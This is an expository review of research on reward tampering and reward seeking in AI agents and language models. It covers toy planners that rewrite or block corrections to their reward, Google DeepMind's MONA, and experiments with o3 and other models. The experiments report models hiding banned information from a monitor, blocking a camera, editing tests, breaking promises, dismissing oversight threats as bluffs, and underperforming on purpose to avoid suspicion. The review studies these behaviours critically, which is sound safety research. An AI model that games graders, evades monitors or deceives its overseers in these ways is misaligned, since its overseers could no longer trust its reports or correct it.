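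An example with two steps shows the difference. The householder wants the floor swept, but a mistake in the scoring rule gives 1 for washing the windows and 0 for sweeping. A correction will arrive after the first step and give 1 for sweeping and 0 for windows. The robot has three first moves worth considering:

- Wash the windows, which earns 1 now and lets the correction arrive.
- Block the correction and wash windows in the time left, which earns 0.6 now and keeps the old rule.
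- Rewrite the rule, which earns 0 now and gives 10 for idling in the second step, with the correction locked out.

In the table, each total is the value of the first step plus the value of the second.

| First move | Planner that maximises observed reward | Today's rule, change foreseen | Today's rule, change ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| wash the windows | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| block the correction | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 | 0.6 + 1 = 1.6 |
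| rewrite the rule | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

The planner that maximises observed reward rewrites the rule. A planner that uses today's rule and predicts the correction blocks it, because after the correction the robot would sweep, which today's rule scores at 0. A planner that uses today's rule but ignores the correction plans to wash windows in both steps. It washes them in the first step, the correction arrives, and the robot then sweeps the floor as the householder wanted.

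The same thing happens in the grid. The agent that foresees the change avoids the user and gathers rocks, while the agent that ignores it neither avoids the user nor touches the tiles, and ends up gathering diamonds.

These results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the robot's rule and trusted the robot more when the rule looked cooperative, the robot would have a reason to change the rule to gain their trust. The reward must also depend on the state of the world and not on which rule is in force. For the agent that foresees changes, the rule must carry no information about how the world works, or the agent might change it to learn from the user's reaction.

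Ignoring a change to the reward function isn't always better, because an agent that protects the function also protects it from accidents. Everitt and colleagues say the choice depends on whether protection from accidents matters more than letting the user make changes. They suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore such changes and that some variants of Sarsa may take them into account, which matches how these algorithms responded to an off switch in Langlois and Everitt's experiments.

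None of this stops the robot from fooling its camera. Suppose the householder has now corrected the rule, which gives 1 whenever the camera shows a clean floor. Sweeping works four times in five, so two steps of sweeping earn 1.6 on average. Taping a photograph of a clean floor over the lens earns 2. All three planners in the table would tape up the photograph, because the rule never changes.

For this problem, Everitt and colleagues turn to AI researcher Bill Hibbard's suggestion to apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs about the world instead of to the image. A robot that remembers taping up a photograph still believes that the floor is dirty, so it earns no reward. But the designer then needs a reward function that can read the agent's internal state correctly, which is a hard problem in itself when the agent is a large neural network.

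### Planners built to maximise reward

For some agents nobody has to argue that reward is the utility, because the definition makes it so. The best known is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed. As *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, AIXI has a probability for every environment that a computer program could simulate. It gives more weight to shorter programs, revises these weights as observations come in, and picks the action with the largest

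Σ w(ν) × E_ν[r_t + r_(t+1) + … + r_m]

where ν is one of the programs, w(ν) is its current weight, and m is the last step that counts. The calculation is far beyond any real computer, so AIXI is useful mainly as a limiting case.

Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, recalls that Hutter's 2005 book already considered whether AIXI might manipulate or threaten the people who give it reward. Hibbard also revisits his own 2001 proposal to reward an AI for human happiness, which it would recognise from faces, voices and body language. He later accepted that such an AI might alter people so that they expressed more happiness, and illustrated this with a drawing of an AI performing brain surgery on the person it was supposed to help.

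In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau study an agent modelled closely on AIXI that can change its own inputs however it likes, an ability they call the "delusion box". According to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a reward maximiser would enter a machine that fed it pleasant delusions, but an agent with a utility function over states of the world would refuse.

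Daniel Dewey drew a related contrast in 2011. Write h for a complete history of actions and observations, and P(h | a) for its probability if the agent takes action a. A reward maximiser picks the action with the largest

Σ P(h | a) × (total reward in h)

Dewey's alternative, which he called observation-utility maximisation, replaces the total reward with a fixed utility function:

Σ P(h | a) × U(h)

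The two can look alike, since U could add up the rewards in h. But U can also depend on the actions. It could give 1 to "sweep, then see a clean floor" and 0 to "tape up a photograph, then see a clean floor", even though the last image is the same. Everitt and colleagues show that if some deterministic policy reliably does the job, there is a function of this kind that avoids input tampering. Their proof uses a function that rewards only the histories this policy produces. They concede that this is impractical, because a designer who knew the policy could just install it.

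Dewey's further proposal, value learning, is for cases where nobody can write U down. The agent keeps a probability for each candidate utility function and maximises

Σ P(h | a) × Σ P(U | h) × U(h)

with the inner sum running over the candidates. Observations, including any rewards, then serve as evidence about what people want. Everitt and colleagues find that under suitable assumptions an agent of this type has no reason to corrupt the evidence, only to make it more informative. Even that could go badly, for example if the agent forcefully interrogated the householder about floors. The agent also needs a correct account of how evidence relates to wishes, and the designer has to supply it, because the agent never observes the true utility.

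### The message and what it refers to

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an agent which learns its goal from observations can never tell whether the goal is the message it receives or what the message reports. Suppose the householder sends a 1 whenever the floor is clean. The robot may conclude that its goal is a clean floor, or that its goal is to receive a 1. No observation can refute the second conclusion, because everything the robot learns about its goal arrives as a message. If the householder catches the robot interfering with the log and punishes it with a 0, that 0 is also a message, so it is consistent with the second conclusion.

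Being unable to refute a theory isn't yet a reason to act on it. But a planner with a long future can afford to test it, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the robot earns 0.8 per step by sweeping, and gives a probability of only 1% to the theory that pressing a button on the log would earn 1 per step. It has n steps left. If the theory is true, pressing from now on gains 0.2 per step, or 0.2n altogether. If it is false, the robot loses 0.8 once and goes back to sweeping. The test is worth making when

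0.01 × 0.2n > 0.99 × 0.8

which is true for any n above 396. A more sceptical robot would need a longer future, but no probability above zero rules the test out for good. And in a system where the log really does determine the reward, the test succeeds.

In an article for The Decoder, the three researchers concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. They reasoned partly that an agent that has taken control of its reward also has a reason to keep that control. The earlier paper *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) describes this as an incentive to gain arbitrary power, including over people. It also describes an agent without that incentive, which eventually learns that its effects on the outside world don't change its reward. The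 proof relies on a formal assumption that the paper tests only empirically.

### What the argument needs, and what training supplies

For the argument about messages to predict how a system behaves, at least four things have to be true of that system:

1. It has competing hypotheses about what its reward depends on, and one of them is that only the recorded number counts.
2. It chooses its actions for the future reward that these hypotheses predict.
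3. It will risk some reward on an experiment if the expected gain is larger.
4. It has a way of intervening that people can't block or quickly reverse.

AIXI meets the first three conditions by definition, but a policy-gradient update meets none of them. It contains no hypotheses about the source of the reward, doesn't choose actions by their predicted reward and doesn't plan tests. As with the service button, it also can't reinforce tampering that the policy never samples. The fourth condition is about the system's surroundings, so it could be true of any system.

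A trained policy that began as a pretrained language model very likely has the hypotheses, but Turner and Christiano disagree about whether it chooses actions for the sake of reward.

An update doesn't protect against tampering that does occur. It uses the rewards recorded in the log, so, like the first planner in the table, it relies on the reward function in force at the time. If the robot happens to rewrite the rule and then idle, REINFORCE weights both actions by a return of 10, and both become much more probable.

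An ordinary policy-gradient algorithm differs from AIXI when the tampering outlasts the episode. Suppose the robot edits the log so that every action in every future episode earns the maximum reward. AIXI would count all of that future reward in favour of the edit. The policy-gradient algorithm credits the edit only with rewards from the episode in which the robot makes it. In later episodes every action earns the same reward, so with an accurate baseline every advantage is zero and θ stops changing. Further training therefore leaves the policy as it was and doesn't make it better at tampering.

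### MONA: rewarding one step at a time

A designer can train a model by crediting each action only with what happens within a step, rather than within a whole episode. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne list such myopia among the remedies they have concerns about. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed a version of it at Google DeepMind, called MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval).

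Their target is multi-step reward hacking, where a policy earns a high return through an undesired strategy, and at least two of its steps are necessary but neither is enough alone. Rewriting the rule and then idling is an example. Ordinary training weights the action at step i by the discounted sum of rewards from that step on, whereas MONA weights it by

rᴵ_i + rᴬ_i

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing how things turn out.

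Under MONA, if the householder gives no approval to any of the robot's three first moves, washing the windows has a weight of 1, blocking the correction 0.6, and rewriting the rule 0. The reward of 10 in the second step no longer reinforces the rewriting. If the householder approved of sweeping, at 2 say, training would favour it over all three. Unlike current-rule planning, MONA doesn't require anyone to say which variable is the reward function, because it removes the path to everything that happens later.

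Farquhar and colleagues prove for the causal influence diagram that an ordinary agent choosing its action at step i has an incentive to control every later state and reward, and that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the action's immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent therefore still has a reason to mislead whoever gives the approval, if it can do so within a single step.

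The researchers tested the idea in three environments. In two of them, they trained Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks. They used the same rewards for ordinary training and MONA.

In the programming task, the model first writes ten tests for a problem and then writes code that has to pass them. Another model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, such as tests that all have the same answer, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a higher observed reward than the model trained with MONA, but did worse on well-made tests it had never seen. The researchers ran each method ten times. They had told the model to act as a bad programmer, because it was otherwise too good at the task to leave room for improvement,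 and they suspect that this affected what it explored.

In the second task, the model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides on the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicts it every time. Under ordinary training, the model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, while its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the rewritten text. It summarised a Welsh teacher's finances favourably, but summarised the same finances doubtfully when the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English". When they made such changes across the data, the ordinary model's score fell sharply. The MONA model's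 score hardly moved, and was about as high as a model could get without using nationality.

The monitor mattered less than one might expect. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so that the model earned reward *for* mentioning nationality, and the ordinary model still hid the information in its summaries. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training, and that this shaped what it explored during training.

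The third environment is closest to the tampering diagrams. An agent in a grid earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step, so a second box is worth up to 100 extra steps. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going into the hole, but if the agent first blocks the camera with one box, it can put both boxes in. An agent that planned one step ahead, with good approval, delivered one box and stopped, while agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave good performance without tampering.

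A variation on the loan task showed that approval must not depend on outcomes. The researchers let a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the result as the approval. The model being trained learned to steer the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. This happened even though each update was still short-sighted, because the approval now depended on the outcome.

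MONA has drawbacks, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems. A policy can learn only long-term plans that the overseer recognises as good. This restriction would probably have ruled out Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that top players at first took for a mistake. MONA also doesn't prevent tampering that takes a single step. In the programming task, the model could write code that just lists the expected answer to each test.

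MONA doesn't guarantee that a policy will avoid longer schemes either. A policy may take the first step of a scheme because that step happens to earn immediate reward. A somewhat longer horizon doesn't reliably earn more reward. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small example in which looking one step ahead earns 91 and looking two steps ahead earns −91. They also acknowledge that a model might pursue schemes that its reinforcement learning never encouraged, because of a character it acquired some other way. If a pretrained model already planned for reward over many steps, MONA wouldn't reinforce it for later gains, but the model could keep planning that way as long as doing so didn't lower its score on each step.

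## Experiments on what trained models pursue

Language models often earn reward in ways their designers didn't intend, which researchers usually call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a program may write code that recognises the automated tests' inputs and prints the expected answers. Reward hacking has led people to ask Alex Turner whether his 2022 essay was wrong to deny that trained policies will come to pursue reward for its own sake.

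### Two behaviours with one name

Turner replies that "reward hacking" has covered two different behaviours since Dario Amodei and colleagues defined it in 2016. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended way to produce results that score well, as the robot did when it emptied its dustbin to sweep up the same dirt again. In what Turner calls reward optimisation, a system tries to raise its reward for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the reward function or editing the log. Turner thinks that nearly all the reward hacking seen so far in language models is specification gaming, whereas his essay was about reward optimisation.

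The hard-coded program fits his description. The model has given up the task as the user understood it, but its program still passes the tests, and nobody has offered the model a score for failing them. It might care about passing tests, expect a grader to reward this, or have a habit left over from training. Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, but this doesn't settle which explanation is right either. If a model writes that it should do something to get higher reward, Turner sees at least four explanations. The model could be using "reward" as loose shorthand for doing well, imitating how AIs talk in its training texts, seeking reward as a means to something else, or seeking reward as an end.

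The best reply to Turner starts from his concession that a model can choose actions because they will score well without ever tampering with the mechanism that produces the score. Such a model would also hard-code the answers, so the rarity of tampering is no better as evidence than the frequency of hacking. Telling the explanations apart requires changing what earns the reward, or what the model believes earns it, and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match.

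### Two early results

In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that normally lay at the right-hand end of a level. The agent learned to run to the right instead, as Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The reward function rewarded collecting the coin wherever it lay, so treating that function as the policy's utility would have led to the wrong prediction once the coin moved. But nothing suggests that this agent had any concept of reward, and the result is little evidence about how a model that has read about graders would behave.

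Two years later, Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tried to lead a language model step by step towards modifying its own reward function. The model did so in well under 1% of trials, which Turner counts as a success for his view. This support is fairly weak, because the experiment measured how often the model tampered when it happened upon the chance, and a model may miss a chance that it would take if someone pointed it out. A policy-gradient update can also make a rare action common if the action gets enough reward when it occurs, as with the robot's service button.

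### The same rewards under different prompts

A language model's answer depends on the prompt, so its policy gives the probability π(a | x) of an answer a to a prompt x. The basic update is then

θ ← θ + α × r × ∇log π(a | x)

and changing x changes the update even if the answer and its reward stay the same. Developers can use this. Researchers at Anthropic reported in November 2025, in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can make it misbehave more widely. According to Højmark and colleagues, such training increases misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in training, and a change to the training prompts can partly prevent this.

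In inoculation prompting, developers tell the model in the training prompt that an exploit is acceptable, and later remove that sentence. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) explains that this ties the exploit to a context that is absent in ordinary use. The reward function can be the same with and without the sentence.

A small calculation, which does not come from a published source, shows how this could work. Let a model hack with probability

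1 / (1 + e^(−(u + v·s)))

where s is 1 if the prompt permits hacking and 0 otherwise. The parameter u is the model's general tendency to hack, and v is its response to permission. Suppose u starts at −2.2 and v at 4.4, so the model hacks 10% of the time without permission and 90% of the time with it. Two training runs then reward hacking until the model hacks 99% of the time in training.

| Prompt in training | u before | u after | Hacking in training, at the end | Hacking without permission |
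|---|---|---|---|---|
| no permission | −2.2 | 4.6 | 99% | 99% |
| permission | −2.2 | −1.0 | 99% | 27% |

In the second run, u + v has to rise by only 2.4, because permission had already made hacking likely. The two parameters have equal slopes, so they split the rise evenly and u goes up by 1.2. Both runs use the same reward function and end with the same success in training, but the resulting models behave very differently in ordinary use.

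The reward function ranks policies only on the prompts used in training, where these two tie. A defender of the utility model could raise this as an objection, but it means that the reward function doesn't predict what either model will do without permission, which is what its users would want to know. Inoculation also isn't a complete remedy. Højmark and colleagues cite 2026 work by Jan Dubiński and others, which found that common interventions can hide misalignment until a particular context triggers it.

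### Rewarding only honest answers

Changing the prompt can also make a model hack more. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, Ariana Azarbal and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, only on honest solutions, and it hacked more. They gave it programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a special case for the wrong one.

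The researchers first told the model to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing, which it did 28% of the time. They sampled ten solutions to each problem, selected honest ones and filtered out any remaining hacks, which left 146 examples. Azarbal checked these by hand and removed two or three hacks that the automated judge had missed. The researchers then trained the model on the examples, once with the original instruction in the prompt and once without it, and tested it on new problems of the same kind.

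Training reduced hacking when the instruction was left in, as expected, but when the instruction was removed, the trained model hacked significantly more than it had before training. The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest code. Half of the examples mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% pointed out that a test was wrong. Training without the instruction taught the model to reason this way unprompted, and on new problems that reasoning more often led to a hack.

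The researchers then trained other OpenAI models on the same 146 examples. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before this training. In every model, training without the instruction led to more hacking than training with it. The effect is therefore unlikely to come only from hidden statistical traces of GPT-4o-mini in the text, since other models shouldn't pick those up. The researchers also report that honest examples without the instruction produced nearly as much hacking as dishonest examples with it. A commenter objected that this comparison is misleading, because the model trained on dishonest examples may have learned mostly to follow the instruction.

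In effect, an honest solution earned 1 and a hack earned 0, yet training moved the model away from honest solutions. This is consistent with the mathematics of the policy gradient, which assumes that the samples come from the policy being updated. Here the samples came from the model under one prompt, and the update changed its behaviour under another, so the average reward was not guaranteed to rise.

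Turner, who had suggested that perfect labels might still produce bad behaviour, takes the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it. A commenter argued that training almost certainly strengthens the reasoning the model writes down, because that reasoning is part of the output, but that it is less certain to strengthen the hidden computation that produced the output. This is because the gradient favours whatever change most easily makes the same words more likely. The experiment mainly tests the claim about written reasoning. Azarbal agreed with commenters that training on the code alone, without the reasoning, would be a valuable next step. So far the effect has appeared in one programming task and a multiple-choice version of it.

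### How often models reason about the grader

Turner conceded that reinforcement learning could strengthen thoughts about reward in a model that already has them. Several developers have now measured such thoughts. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined checkpoints (copies saved during training) of its reasoning model o3 from a stretch of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. "Metagaming" here means reasoning about feedback or oversight that isn't part of the scenario in the prompt. For instance, a model asked to fix code may speculate about hidden tests that will run afterwards.

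Metagaming increased over this training, both in tests of capability and in tests of whether the model behaves as intended. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase, since metagaming also rose in a test where the reasoning stayed about the same length. In one test, the model learned that a high score would block its deployment, and reasoning about being evaluated became more common as training went on. It didn't become more common when a low score blocked deployment instead. The reasoning therefore depends on the incentives in the scenario and isn't just a verbal habit.

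A model's reasoning about oversight doesn't reliably predict what it does. In one test, the model was asked to fill in a private survey about what it wanted and then give a copy to a safety board, which could deny it upgrades. Over training, the model reasoned about oversight more and more, but the share of misaligned actions ended close to where it had started.

Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects. Between the late checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% to 58.3% of samples, in a test with an impossible coding task. In the test where a high score blocks deployment, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. In a test that gives the model an incentive to falsify logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and misaligned actions from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI can't yet tell whether the model in this last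 test stopped thinking about oversight or only stopped writing about it. Such reasoning is rare in everyday use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

Models may reason about the grader without writing it down. On tests designed to reveal interest in the grader, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took final actions aimed at it in 39–42%. They also cite findings from the safety reports that Anthropic published with its 2026 models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation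 of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

That intervention shows that the representation helps the model earn reward, but not that the model values reward. Similarly, an exam candidate who stopped thinking about the examiner might lose marks whatever they cared about. A case from Claude Mythos Preview fits a simple desire for a high score even less well. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious. An agent whose utility was the score would do this only if it expected to lose more points by arousing suspicion than by submitting the worse solution.

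Models also investigate how their work is scored. The evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with that set-up. An agent that wanted only to pass the tests would have the same reason to look at them as one that wanted reward.

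The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's overview *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites Thaman's finding that 72% of reward-hacking episodes include an explicit rationale. Thaman suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. If those rationales are sincere, the models believe they are doing the task and haven't chosen reward over it, but a model pursuing reward could write the same rationales.

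### A reward hint against an instruction

*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler experiment, in which the instruction conflicts with the reward. The prompt contains an instruction to give one kind of number, odd or even, and a hint that the other kind will earn the reward. Under several wordings of the instruction, the o3 checkpoint from late in the capabilities training followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released model.

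The researchers then made the hint harder to use and riskier to follow. They encoded it in brainfuck, a programming language that is notoriously hard to read, and the late checkpoint decoded it by reasoning alone and followed it. They told the model that following the hint would be misaligned, and it sometimes still followed it. They also told it that humans would review its reasoning whenever it followed the hint. This didn't stop it either, and in some transcripts it decided that the threat was a bluff because nobody could review so much data.

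Of these experiments, this one comes closest to offering reward without the task, because a model that gives an odd number when the task is to give an even one has failed completely. But the model may have understood the task differently. The researcher who replied to comments on the post says that the late checkpoint often reasons its way to misaligned actions by supposing that the developer wants to see whether it is cunning enough, and a model that believes this would see following the hint as the task.

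One commenter argued that only a model that cares about reward in the current episode would behave this openly, since a model with longer-term plans would avoid revealing its misalignment. The researcher disagreed, because this checkpoint had not yet gone through safety training. It had never been penalised for looking misaligned, so it might not have seen openness as a disadvantage. It might also have thought that its developers would deploy it anyway. The researcher concluded that nobody could tell whether the model wanted reward as an end or as a means.

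### Changing what a model believes about the grader

A capable model may recognise a hint in the prompt as a test. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, therefore changed the model's beliefs by training. They wrote thousands of documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides, set in a world where the grader prefers one thing and the users or OpenAI's leadership prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences reversed. Both copies then did the same programming tasks, with prompts that didn't mention these preferences.

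In an earlier version of the experiment, the model learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks. It might have inferred that users like them too, and used them to please users. The reversal rules out this explanation because the documents now say that users prefer single quotation marks.

Let R₁ be the rate of some behaviour when the grader is supposed to favour it and the other party to oppose it, and let R₂ be the rate with the preferences reversed. The measure is the difference in log-odds,

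Δ = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

which is positive if the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is broader than choosing reward without the task, so "grader-following" is a clearer name for what Δ measures.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party for all three. On three other sets of tasks, it did so for the grader and leadership versions, but the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training, since the original model already favoured the grader.

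They then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints, using choices of programming style such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, grader-following increased between the early and late checkpoints whether the grader was paired with the users, the leadership or an invented EU law. The gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little. On two of the four main sets of tasks, the evidence for an increase was mixed.

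One experiment tests the model's honesty. The model promises a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then finds it can't finish the job without the tool. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise. The last column gives the result of applying the formula above to the rounded rates.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
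|---|---|---|---|
| early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it saw any of the documents, so learning that the grader rewards completion didn't make it less honest, but learning that the grader rewards honesty made it keep its promise. The early checkpoint became more honest under both sets of documents, probably because both mentioned honesty repeatedly. The late checkpoint's honesty therefore appears to depend heavily on whether it expects a grader to reward honesty. The same pattern appeared in the test with falsified logs.

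Reward hacking also seems to make models follow the grader more generally. Redwood Research had used reinforcement learning to train two models that passed coding tests by editing the test files. In one of the style choices, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in its hacking version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 points to 15. The documents never mentioned editing test files, so a narrow habit of doing so wouldn't explain the change.

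These results count against the view that training leaves only fixed habits. No reward function from o3's real training can explain why one copy of the late checkpoint prefers single quotation marks and the other prefers double, so predicting each copy's preference requires the reward function that copy believes in. This resembles the test for agents in *Discovering Agents*, which checks whether a policy would change if its actions had different effects, though here the researchers change beliefs rather than the effects themselves.

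These experiments don't show that the model would give up the task for reward. Either kind of quotation mark gives a working program, and in the honesty experiment, breaking its promise lets the model complete the task. The model instead disregards its promise and the wishes of OpenAI's leadership. Højmark and colleagues also say that their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval as an end from one that wants it as a means.

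Another explanation is that the late checkpoint remembers the documents better while it works. In ten of the 14 sets of tasks, it mentioned the documents' claims in about 11% of its longest stretches of reasoning, compared with 1% for the early checkpoint. But all the checkpoints could recall the grader's preference almost perfectly when asked, and the increase in grader-following remained when the researchers compared stretches of reasoning of similar length. The researchers think a real change in what the model pursues is more likely.

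A simpler version of the experiment, which stated the two preferences in the prompt, found no increase between the early and late checkpoints. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to models recognising the conflict as a test. GPT-5.5, for example, sometimes wrote code in the users' preferred style for this reason. Their explanation is plausible, but they trust the document method partly because it gives the trend they expected, and they had to adjust it extensively to get reliable results. The evidence for a trend also comes from a single training run.

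### Reflexes and the pursuit of reward

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes reflexes that reward has instilled from the flexible pursuit of reward, and argues that most of the bad habits users notice are reflexes. Some Claude models, for example, tend to exaggerate how well their work has gone. When a user tells such a model that this is annoying, it readily agrees and then keeps exaggerating. If it were trying to please the user, or even to fool a careless judge, the complaint should have changed its behaviour.

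A co-author of the metagaming study objected that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants, citing the experiments with documents. The essay's author accepted those results and said the claim was about particular contexts, so the two positions are compatible. A model might pursue a grader's approval in a programming task that resembles its training, and follow old habits in a long conversation about software design. Højmark and colleagues likewise describe reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs.

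Another commenter suggested why the same training might produce both kinds of behaviour. When the tests are simple, a model can often guess what earns reward and pursue it directly. When the prompt is realistic and the grader is complicated, guessing is harder, and doing what a reasonable user would want may be the easiest way to score well. On this account, making the grader harder to predict would change what the model learns to pursue, even if the grader's judgements stayed equally accurate on average. Nobody in the exchange cited an experiment that tests this.

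### What a decisive experiment would need

Turner has published the conditions under which he would accept that training had produced a reward optimiser. Given a clear choice, the model would have to prefer getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks. This preference would have to come from ordinary reinforcement learning, without instructions or examples that taught the model to maximise reward. The model would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it or deceiving whoever assigns it. He predicts that nobody will find such a model.

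His last condition seems too strict. Suppose a faulty grader accepts empty files. A model that reliably submitted an empty file for a high score, when it could have submitted a working program for no score, would be choosing reward over the task without tampering with anything.

A choice like this would be more informative if researchers also varied what happens to the score. The table shows what four kinds of model would do if each believed what the researchers told it. In the first two columns, the empty file gets the score and the program gets none.

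| What the model pursues | The score is used in training | The score is deleted unread | The program earns the score instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| a working program | program | program | program |
| the score itself | empty file | empty file | program |
| influence that a good score brings | empty file | either | program |
| nothing; it has a habit of handing in empty files | empty file | empty file | empty file |

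The middle column separates wanting the score as an end from wanting it as a means, which none of the experiments above does. It corresponds to the step in *Discovering Agents* that cuts a variable's effects to test whether an agent values the variable itself. The last column identifies habits. The researchers would also need to show that the model could write the program and knew about the fault in the grader, since otherwise its choice might reflect only its abilities.

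They would have to repeat the experiment on checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, since a pretrained model might imitate fictional AIs that crave reward. Turner would also want to see the result in a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI, or some other evidence that the behaviour didn't come from such fiction. Varying the training prompts while keeping the rewards fixed would show how much the result depends on the reward function.

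The hardest part would be making the model believe the set-up. The late o3 checkpoint sometimes dismissed a plain statement that humans would review its reasoning, and it might also doubt that anyone would delete its score. Training on documents could teach the model this belief without stating it in the prompt, but Højmark and colleagues aren't sure that this will keep working, because a more capable model might notice that someone had changed its beliefs and hide its goals.
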